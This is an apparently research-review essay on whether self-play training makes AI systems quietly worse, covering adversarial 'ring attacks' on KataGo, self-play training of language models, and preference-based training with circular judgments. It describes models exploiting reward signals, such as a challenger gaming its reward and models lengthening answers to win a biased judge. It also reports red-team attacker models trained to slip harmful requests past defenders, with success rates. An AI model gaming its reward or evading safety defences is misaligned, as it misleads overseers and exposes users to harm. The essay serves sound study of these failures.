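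The defences did make attacks harder. Two attackers that trained against the nine-round network without access to its earlier versions won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096. Stopping a known attack also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defending networks. Yet each defence seems to have taught the network about particular rings rather than rings in general. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu describes the attack on the transformer and one of the attacks on the nine-round network as ring attacks too. A human who knows how to stop one ring attack can stop nearly all of them, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

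The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, so these results don't show whether its current networks resist ring attacks. Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream in August 2026 that humans can now beat the best Go programs with deliberately messy play, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers first found the trick by setting a very weak AI against a strong one. His description sounds like the ring attack, but it is a player's account, not a test of a particular network.

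### Why self-play missed it

In self-play, both sides use the same network. If that network misjudges rings, neither side is likely to set a trap with one, so neither loses games by failing to see such a trap. Training is then unlikely to correct the mistake, however long it continues. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, but they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

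An archive of KataGo's own checkpoints would probably not have helped, because those earlier versions didn't play this way either. An exploiter that started from scratch might have found the trick, but only with enough training. The ring attacker played about a million games, and for much of its training it almost never beat KataGo with search.

A network can have the same blind spot throughout its training, so KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones isn't enough to show competitive degradation. The weakness is forgetting only if an earlier version could judge rings correctly and a later one lost the ability.

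### Did the weakness grow during training?

The best evidence that the weakness grew comes from the transformer and a smaller convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison. The team played saved checkpoints of both networks against two fixed ring attackers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. As they got stronger at ordinary Go, they lost more often to the original attacker.

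Hidden degradation would produce this pattern, in which a visible gain in strength hides a growing weakness. However, the vulnerability appeared early, while the networks were still improving fast, and competitive degradation begins only after that phase. The attackers had also trained against networks much stronger than the early checkpoints, so a fixed attacker may win more often against later checkpoints simply because those checkpoints play more like the agent it learned to beat.

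Wang and colleagues found that testing with a fixed attacker can be misleading. Early in its training, their attacker learned to beat a very early KataGo checkpoint, but it won less often against that checkpoint as it adapted to later networks. The team's Go expert suspected that the early checkpoint was no better at seeing the traps than the later networks. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save its stones. Anyone who tested only the later attacker might have concluded that KataGo was safe at first and became vulnerable later.

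The attack in which KataGo gives away two stones raised the same question, because it seemed to succeed only against fairly recent networks. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions the attacker had produced. He therefore thought it more likely that the attacker was specialised in steering one particular network into the trap than that the weakness was new.

Other checkpoint results give little support to the idea of a steady decline. The ring attacker trained against the December 2023 network also beat earlier networks of the same design, going back to March 2023, so that weakness wasn't new. Some weaknesses also shrank. A checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played at random, but none of the simple scripted attacks won more than 45% of its games against the June 2022 network.

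### How to tell a growing weakness from an old one

Training new attackers on an equal budget against early, middle and late checkpoints would remove the bias towards the late ones. But an early checkpoint is weak enough to lose to ordinary good play, so its attackers might win without exploiting any special weakness. Researchers could exclude those cases by counting only attackers that lose to a fixed novice-level opponent.

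A second test could measure the misjudgment directly. Tseng and colleagues built a small position with a ring in which Black is winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of victory at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White dropped to 1.7%. Researchers could show every checkpoint hundreds of such pairs and compare its error on the ring with its error on the nearly identical position. This would work even for a checkpoint that rarely reaches such rings in its own games.

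If the gap between the two errors is large from the start and stays the same, the weakness was always there. If the gap widens while new attackers need less and less training to win, the weakness grew. The case for hidden degradation becomes strong if both changes happen after the rapid gains are over, while each new network still beats its predecessor.

It would be stronger still if the weakness, or whatever produces it, helped a network win ordinary games. Results from the nine-round network hint at this. The original KataGo network beats the nine-round network in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, even though the original loses to the original ring attacker and the nine-round network beats that attacker. A pool that chose between the two networks by playing them against each other would therefore keep the vulnerable one. But the extra training may have weakened the nine-round network for unrelated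 reasons, such as Tseng and colleagues switching off some KataGo training features to keep the experiment simple. KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger while a small share of their games started from ring positions, so learning to resist a known attack doesn't have to make a network weaker in ordinary games.

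## Language models trained by playing against themselves

Developers use self-play to train language models by having them play text-based games, set problems for copies of themselves, or try to trick those copies into giving harmful answers. Most experiments so far involve small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions from outside the training process. In some runs, the models improved for a few rounds and then got worse, so these runs are natural places to look for competitive degradation.

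### Games played as text

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner's reward is 1, the loser's is -1, and a draw gives 0. The program compares each result with the running average for the same game and side. It then makes the model more likely to write text that led to above-average results and less likely to write text that led to below-average ones.

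After 400 training steps, the model Qwen3-4B-Base had improved by two measures. Its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its average win rate against an outside opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, rose from 18.7% to 59.5% across six games, three of which it had never trained on.

The model's results against itself are less informative. At steps 16, 128 and 384, it won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that self-play keeps the challenge constant, but a model that had stopped improving or was cycling through strategies could produce similar figures. If such small leads added up as Elo ratings assume, the model at step 384 would beat the original in roughly 80% of games. A match between the two would test for cycling and take little compute.

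In games with unequal sides, a self-play win rate also depends on how well the model plays the other side. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to outlast the villagers. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini's own villagers.

SPIRAL did fail in one variant, which lacked a separate average for each side. The model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average benchmark score fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the learning signal. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, so a single average gives that player too much credit for winning. This failure is closer to erosive than to competitive degradation.

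Later projects have mostly added more games. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new games and obtained 336 verified variants. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on games that a larger model had played against itself raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Qwen's own self-play then raised the average to 64.9%, so most of the gain came from the larger model's games.

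*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compares self-play with training against a fixed opponent. After 40 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on the training games rose from 56.7% to 68.6% with self-play, and to 68.1% when it played alongside frozen teammates against the larger Gemma-3-27B. Forty steps are far too few to show what happens once the early gains end.

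### Problems that a model sets for itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out whichever is missing. Python runs the code and checks the answer.

The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed. Otherwise it earns 1 - p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns the proposer 7/8, and one solved in seven earns it 1/8. Models specialised in code gained 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

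*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the outside check. It starts with two copies of a model and trains them in turn. The Challenger writes maths problems, and the Solver answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the official answer, whether or not it is correct. If a share s of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is the smaller of s and 1 - s, which is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger also loses reward for repeating itself within a batch. The program discards problems with s below 0.3 or above 0.8, and trains the Solver to give the official answers to the rest.

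Huang and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on maths benchmarks, but the gain disappeared in longer runs. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's maths average peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting score of 42.6. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same peak in a ten-round run, followed by a fall to 34.6, well below the 46.2 it reports for the untrained model.

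### Why R-Zero declines

One cause is that many of the Challenger's questions are invalid. Li, Huang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 of its questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter lowered the share further, to 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it. The filter keeps questions to which the Solver gives inconsistent answers, and questions with missing or contradictory information often produce such answers.

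Bad answers are a second cause. By the tenth round, the official answer was verifiably correct for only 2.1% of the valid questions. About half of all questions were valid by then, so about 1% of the Challenger's questions had a verifiably correct answer.

A controlled comparison supports the first explanation. Li, Huang and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions, which shared the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The model trained on the repaired set finished at 49.9, and the model trained on the unrepaired set finished at 46.5. The repairs may have improved the questions in other ways too, but the comparison is still much stronger evidence than two trends that coincide.

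*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a milder decline in a similar system. The system's simplest version peaked at 69.5% in round three and fell to 68.0% by round seven. The accuracy of its self-generated answers fell from 83% to 65% over the first five rounds, though harder questions may explain part of the drop. An improved version peaked later, at 72.3% in round five, and lost about a point over the next two rounds.

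R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in round one and 69% in round five. The repetition penalty did not detect this because it compared the wording of questions, not the mathematics. Li, He and colleagues found that the share of questions that duplicated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty fell. This resembles hidden degradation in that one measure improved while a problem grew, but the cause was a poor measure of variety, not a circle of matchups.

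Li, Huang and colleagues tried to fix both problems in a system called R-Quest, which rewards the Challenger only for questions that seem valid and new. Over ten rounds, R-Quest stayed above R-Zero's best score and finished at 51.9. Removing the check for new questions led to a mild decline, while removing the check for valid ones made the model collapse late in the run. Invalid questions therefore seem to do more damage than repeated ones, at least in this system.

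Tasks that are too easy or too hard are a less likely cause, though the evidence is indirect. R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds, and its Solver's accuracy on each new set of questions, measured before training on them, stayed between 47% and 51%. R-Zero aims for a similar level, but a broken question can earn the same reward as a hard one, because both divide the Solver's answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) mentions a related explanation from earlier work, in which the question writer learns to exploit its reward.

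Forgetting may contribute to the decline. R-Diverse mixes old questions into the Solver's training, and removing them lowers its final score from 52.6 to 51.2. Li, He and colleagues also tested the Solver from each round on the questions from every round, much like the comparisons with ancestors described earlier. Accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 55.0% to 60.5% over the run, with no sign of forgetting. But performance didn't decline in this run, so the same test on R-Zero would be more useful.

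Circular matchups are a poor explanation for R-Zero's decline because a new Solver never has to beat an old one. The Challenger isn't rewarded for defeating the Solver either, since it gets no reward when all the Solver's attempts give the same wrong answer. The decline fits the definition of erosive degradation because wrong official answers add noise to the selection of the Solver's winning attempts.

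### Fixed marking and a fixed exam

Klimenko's particles have no strength apart from their results against other particles, but a checkable answer provides a standard that doesn't depend on the opponent. If Python marks every version of a solver on the same 100 problems, the scores put the versions in a single order, so they can't form a circle in which each version beats the next.

This argument needs both fixed marking and a fixed set of problems. In Absolute Zero, Python fixes the marking but the model keeps writing new problems. Imagine three solvers, each with a different strongest subject:

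| Solver | Algebra | Geometry | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Solvers A, B and C all average 60%, but B beats A on geometry, C beats B on counting, and A beats C on algebra. If the problems changed subject in that order, each replacement would look like progress even though the average stayed the same. If each new solver's scores were a few points lower, the sequence of wins could be the same while the average fell.

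An outside benchmark also keeps the problems the same, so it can serve as Klimenko's reference group. It detects a decline but prevents one only if developers use it to decide which checkpoint to keep, as many do. In their main comparison, Li, Huang and colleagues use each method's best round, which is a sensible way to choose a model but leaves out what happened in later rounds.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tests how much the check on training data matters. A proposer writes short programs and a solver predicts their output. Normally, the system runs the programs to decide which tasks may enter training. Removing this check caused a collapse that didn't reverse, whatever the rewards. If the solver still learned from its own signals, giving only the proposer access to verified answers made the collapse faster than giving access to neither.

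The rules of tic-tac-toe also determine the winner with certainty, but they don't provide a fixed standard. A win shows only that one side beat the other, and in SPIRAL the other side is a copy of the model, which changes at every update.

For advice, essays or persuasion, no program can check the answer. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver, so in principle both the marking and the problems can drift. Some projects use something outside the model to guide training. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger a few human-written examples, and *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents, relies on an external search environment.

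### Attackers and defenders

Safety researchers train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to try to get it past the defender, and the defender replies. A separate model judges whether the reply is safe. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes one side while updating the other.

Researchers train the attacker along with the defender because fixed attacks are too easy to learn. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that a defender trained only on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did poorly on outside benchmarks. A defender trained through self-play learned more slowly but became more robust.

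However, the attacker can get worse. *DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026) tested attackers on 600 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced an unsafe reply, first from four models the attackers had not trained against and then from MAGIC's own defender.

| Attacker | Four outside models | MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
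| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% |

MAGIC's attacker lost two-thirds of its strength against outside models between steps 150 and 300. This decline doesn't look like competitive degradation, because the attacker also got worse against the defender it was supposed to beat.

Yu and colleagues blame a loss of variety, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also found that such training tends to make attacks more alike. But the measurements support this explanation only weakly. Yu and colleagues sorted attacks into 120 combinations of topic and style. MAGIC's late attacks covered 46% of the combinations and DACE's covered 88%. But their entropies were 3.38 and 3.46, equivalent to about 29 and 32 equally common combinations, so most of DACE's extra combinations must have been rare.

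Disengagement is another possible cause. If the defender refuses almost everything, nearly all attacks earn the same low reward and the attacker has little to learn from. DACE's attacker also faced a strong defender, but it earned a bonus for unusual attacks, which could have kept it learning. Giving MAGIC's attacker a weaker defender halfway through training would help test this.

DACE protects its defender from forgetting by storing successful attacks and reusing them. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated threat is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Both counts shrink by about a tenth each round, so older results count for less. Like AlphaStar's sampling rule, this favours opponents that still win.

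Yu and colleagues measure forgetting by checking whether attacks that worked earlier now work more often. This can miss forgetting in the usual sense. If an attack worked at first, failed once the defender learned to resist it, and later worked again, comparing the first and last results would show no change.

Their comparison of checkpoints, which matched attackers and defenders from different rounds, is more informative. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker. If the ranking never depends on the opponent, those checkpoints cannot form a circle.

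This is the most direct evidence against circular matchups in language-model self-play, but it comes from a system that stores old attacks. The differences are also small. Attackers succeeded in 1.56% to 3.44% of attempts against defenders from their own round. If the test used 320 requests, which would fit those percentages, the highest and lowest rates differ by six requests.

A low attack success rate inside the pool is also weak evidence of safety against outside attackers. After training, an outside attacker that could spread a request over several messages and try ten strategies still got an unsafe reply for 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9% before training.

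### Do language models beat one another in circles?

*Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports circles among language models in board games, based on three rounds in which every model played every other. Three games per pairing are too few to establish a circle. If A beats B in 60% of games and B beats C in 60%, Elo ratings would predict that A beats C in 69%. When each pairing is decided by the best of three games, the three players will still appear to form a circle about 19% of the time.

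*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data, from a poker tournament with ten models and 20,000 hands per pairing. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches and Gemini 3 Flash in 55%. This could happen without a circle of models that each beat the next, because the tournament ranked models by chips won and GPT-5 mini lost many chips in its defeats. GPT-5.2 won all nine of its pairings, Grok 4 won three and GPT-5 mini won two. These totals fit a strict order with GPT-5.2 first, Grok 4 seventh, GPT-5 mini eighth and the two Gemini models last.

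The models' ranking changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost chips at poker. Klimenko points out that combining several rankings can produce a circle, so training on a mixture of games could create circles even if each game had a clear hierarchy.

These tests compare finished models from different developers. Successive checkpoints of one model are much more alike, and Cebra and Strang's theorems suggest that similar competitors often form a hierarchy. *Digital Red Queen* counted circles among successive champions, but the champions were programs written by a language model that didn't itself learn. None of the projects described here appears to have published a tournament among all the checkpoints of a language model trained on zero-sum games.

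### Which conditions hold

The table applies Klimenko's five conditions, and the requirement of a near-steady state, to each form of training.

| Condition | Text games (SPIRAL) | Checked tasks (Absolute Zero) | Self-marked tasks (R-Zero) | Attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head results decide what spreads | Partly | No, Python decides | No, agreement decides | Partly |
| Copying is imperfect, with errors outside the Gibbs family | Yes | Yes, loosely | Yes, loosely | Yes |
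| Matchups are intransitive | Possible in poker, unmeasured between checkpoints | Impossible on fixed tasks, unmeasured as tasks change | No contests between versions | Not seen in DACE, unmeasured elsewhere |
| Circles exist among similar versions | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | No contests between versions | Not seen in DACE, unmeasured elsewhere |
| Each version meets only nearby opponents | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes in MAGIC, no in DACE |
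| The decline follows a near-steady state | No decline reported | No decline reported | No, it follows the peak almost at once | Unclear for MAGIC's attacker |

The first condition holds only partly for text games and for attack and defence, because results steer the updates but a new version doesn't have to win a match to replace the old one. The second condition holds because a training update is meant to produce a copy that beats its parent, which a Gibbs mutation never does. It holds only loosely for Absolute Zero and R-Zero, because their solvers don't compete with their predecessors.

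SPIRAL comes closest to Klimenko's model because its language model plays only against its current self, never against earlier versions. Kuhn poker also makes circles possible. Good play requires some random bluffing, so every non-random strategy loses on average to some other non-random strategy. There are finitely many of these, so moving repeatedly from one to another that beats it must eventually lead back to a strategy already visited.

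But Kuhn poker and tic-tac-toe are so small that a model might approach perfect play before a slow decline could begin. The benchmarks also measure reasoning, not skill at the games, so a model could get worse at poker while its maths scores held steady. A more demanding test would use a larger game with several competing styles and no stored opponents, and would continue long after the early gains had ended.

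## Training on pairwise judgments that can go in circles

Developers often train language models on comparisons when no program can check the answers, as with essays and advice. A judge, either a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. These judgments don't have to form a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a model could beat its predecessor at every step and still end up where it started, or worse.

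### One score per answer

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, describe it, developers first collect judgments on pairs of answers. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(y) - r(y′)))

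Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

This is the Elo formula in different units. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88%. Like Elo ratings, the scores put all answers in a single order, so they can't represent judgments that go in circles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage, because real judgments may not be transitive.

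*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three groups of people. One group always prefers B to A, another A to C, and the third C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, the overall preferences form a circle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each two-thirds of the time. If the group that prefers B to A shrinks to 31.3% and the other two grow to 34.3% each, A gets the highest score. A model that only maximised the score would then always answer A, although people would still choose B over A about 66% of the time. If that group grew slightly instead, the model would always answer B.

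A fixed reward model has one advantage: a language model can't go in a circle if its score keeps rising. But many developers collect new comparisons after each round and fit the reward model again. Munos and colleagues point out that an answer's score depends on which other answers the judge compared it with. A new reward model may therefore rank old answers differently, so the language model can again go in a circle across rounds.

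### How three criteria make a circle

Suppose that a judge picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |

Answer B beats answer A on clarity and brevity, C beats B on accuracy and brevity, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. Each criterion alone ranks the three answers consistently, but choosing the answer that wins on most criteria leads in a circle. A fourth answer, D, beats C on accuracy and clarity but is worse than A on all three criteria. A model that moved from A to B to C to D would have won every comparison along the way.

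Klimenko shows that the circle disappears if the judge can convert the criteria to a common unit and add them up. A, B and C would then tie, and D would lose to all of them. He uses a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that, if the criteria have no common unit, circles are possible under any rule that looks only at the two answers being compared, ranks one answer higher when every criterion favors it, and doesn't simply copy one criterion. Circles can also arise when a judge overlooks small differences, as in his simulation of risk and benefit.

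*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such circles in benchmark results for language models on MMLU, a set of exams in many subjects. For each subject, it compared pairs of models by majority vote across three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and length of output. Circles were widespread when the measures covered both accuracy and efficiency. The criterion was easy to meet, though, because a subject counted as circular if any set of three measures produced a circle.

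### How often judges go in circles

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography. Each criterion had 80 prompts and five designers. No single designer's published choices form a circle, but designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some circles. The majority preferences of the five designers formed a circle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and on 84 of the 720 prompts overall (12%). Random rankings would produce circles on 21% of prompts.

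Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, partly obscured by individual differences. Factions with opposite tastes would have pushed the rate above 21%. The conclusion is reasonable for the panel as a whole, but the rate was significantly below chance on only four of the nine criteria. With five voters, noise alone could also have produced many of the remaining circles.

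Model judges vary more. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare answers from trios of language models to the 805 prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments went in a circle on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The circles were partly caused by position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of whether it comes first or second.

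These circles occur on individual prompts. When Xu and colleagues averaged the judgments over all prompts and both orders of presentation, they found no circle among 20 models. In training, a new model usually has to beat the old one on average, so circles on single prompts matter less if they point in different directions and cancel out.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used language models as judges to compare long answers to factual questions. GPT-4o's judgments went in a circle in 4.7% of trios, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. The paper doesn't give the number of trios, so it is hard to say how reliable the differences are.

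More capable models seem to be more consistent. In a test based on Quora questions, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of -0.67 between capability and the probability of a circle across 20 models. The correlation was -0.60 among the 14 models without a strong position bias. But in a second test, which used professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only -0.25 and not statistically significant.

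*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges comparing pairs went in circles more often when they wrote out their reasoning first, even though this made them more accurate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that repeated samples from one model can mix several orders that are each transitive, and that the combined result can be circular, as with the three groups of people.

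A poor fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't prove that preferences go in a circle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) gives a statistical test for a cyclic part in the results, but notes that preferences go in a circle only if this part outweighs the ordinary scores. If answer A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60% and A beats C in only 55%, the results don't fit the model, but the answers still rank in the order A, B, C.

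### Treating preference as a game

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. A preference model reads two answers together and estimates the probability that people would prefer one to the other. Training then looks for the language model π* that does best against its toughest rival:

π* = arg max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, and a model that reaches it wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. In the example with the shrunken group, a model at equilibrium answers A and B 34.3% of the time each and C 31.3%, so a small change in the population changes its answers only slightly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the model has to vary its answers at equilibrium unless one answer beats every other.

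Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the method of Wu and colleagues, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge compares them with one another. Training then changes the probability of each answer according to

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × exp(η × P(y preferred to π_old))

where η is the step size. Answers that beat the model's typical answer become more likely, and the others become less likely. This is the multiplicative-weights rule, which spirals away from the balanced mixture in rock-paper-scissors. Wu and colleagues accordingly prove convergence only for the average of the models from all rounds. After T rounds, the average's distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/√T.

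Like other guarantees for averages, this one doesn't cover the last model, which is the one developers normally release. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) says that using the average of large language models is impractical because of the storage and computation required.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, gives a guarantee for the last model. Its opponent is a blend of the current model and a fixed reference model μ, usually the one that training started from:

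π_blend(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1 - ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ)

π_new(y) ∝ π_blend(y) × exp(η × P(y preferred to π_blend))

The constant τ sets how strongly μ pulls the model back. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the divergence between the last model and the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. This equilibrium belongs to a modified game that penalises departures from μ, so it may differ from the equilibrium of the original preferences. The bound is also loose. If τ is 0.1, it guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 updates.

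Later methods remove some of these limits. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the last model converge to the equilibrium of the original game. The proofs for SPPO and Nash-MD treat the probability of each answer as freely adjustable, but changing a neural network's response to one prompt also affects its responses to others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a more realistic setting and proves that the last model converges under simple self-play. It also identifies a possible stability problem and introduces a stabilised version of the method to address it.

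A fixed reference model works a little like a stored opponent, because part of it remains in every opponent the new model faces. SPPO instead uses the previous round's model as the reference, so the reference changes each round.

Munos and colleagues compared the methods on summarising text, with a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. A Nash-MD model trained against an opponent that included a small share of the reference model beat the pure self-play model in 59% of comparisons. A model trained only to beat the fixed starting model won just 21% against the self-play model. In the full results, excluding two averaged models, only one of the 220 trios formed by the other 12 models is circular. Its three win rates are 51.1%, 50.1% and 50.1%, so noise could easily explain it. These models came from different training methods, not successive rounds of one method, but they show that self-play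 on preferences can produce models with an almost perfect ranking.

### Rounds in which each model beats the last

Wu and colleagues also provide the most useful data on repeated rounds. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds with each of three methods: SPPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO uses win probabilities directly instead of a Bradley-Terry score. Each round used about 20,000 new prompts. The judge was PairRM, a small model that compares two answers at a time and whose judgments need not be transitive.

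When PairRM is the judge, newer versions beat older ones under all three methods. The table compares these results with outside measures. The win rate is against GPT-4-Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval, corrected for length because the judge there tends to favour long answers. GSM8K is a test of school maths.

| Model | Corrected win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% | 1,676 | 41.9% |
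| DPO, round 1 | 23.8% | 1,723 | 40.3% |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.2% | 2,028 | 40.0% |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.3% | 2,189 | 32.3% |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.8% | 1,693 | 43.8% |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.1% | 2,660 | 39.2% |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.1% | 2,760 | 37.5% |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8% | 1,855 | 43.8% |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9% | 2,019 | 44.4% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 2,163 | 42.7% |

Between rounds 1 and 3, IPO's answers grew 63% longer while its corrected win rate and its maths score both fell. DPO's maths score fell by almost eight points in its last round, too large a drop to attribute to chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. PairRM's verdicts alone would have suggested steady progress.

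SPPO used the same judge and prompts but improved on AlpacaEval in every round and lost little in maths. The training rule therefore matters as well as the judge. Wu and colleagues credit SPPO's stronger regularisation, though they can't explain why its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, dropped from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round before recovering to 7.59 by the third.

Answers also get longer when a model acts as its own judge. Wu and colleagues cite results for a 70-billion-parameter model that rated its own answers. Over three rounds, its win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its average answer length rose from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Because the win rate wasn't corrected for length, it's unclear how much of the gain came from longer answers. The judge also changed in every round, so no single standard applied throughout.

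The IPO results resemble Klimenko's simulation of benefit and risk, with PairRM's approval as the benefit and the loss of accuracy as the risk. But that simulation depends on an intransitive rule, and a simpler kind of judge could produce the same table.

### Circular judgment or a biased judge

Suppose a judge adds up quality and length, counting every 500 extra characters as one point. In each round, the model writes 500 more characters and loses 0.4 points of quality, so it beats its predecessor by 0.6 points. After ten rounds it has lost four points of quality, but it beats the original by six. This judge is transitive, and the model has learned to exploit the judge's fixed bias toward length.

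Judge models do have such biases. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO did well with PairRM in the last round because PairRM favours longer answers.

Measures of consistency can't reveal a fixed bias. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a coefficient that compares the number of circular trios, T, with the largest number possible:

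ζ = 1 - T / T_max

A judge whose judgments never go in circles scores 1, and one that decides by coin toss scores close to 0 if there are many items. The judge that rewards length would also score 1. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend checking whether separate runs give the same ranking. In their tests on homelessness services and emergency care, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen was the most consistent between runs.

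Comparing later models with earlier ones can help distinguish the two explanations. If the training judge has a fixed bias, it prefers later models to all earlier ones, and only a different judge or an outside test reveals the decline. If its judgments are circular, it may prefer an early model to the latest one. Developers should therefore save the model from every round, have the training judge compare all pairs on the same new prompts in both orders, and measure quality separately.

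| Training judge's verdict on the latest model against the earliest | Outside quality holds or rises | Outside quality falls |
|---|---|---|
| Latest wins | Progress | A fixed bias is the simplest explanation |
| Latest loses, although each model beat the one before | Cycling, or a change of style | Circular judgment, possibly competitive degradation |

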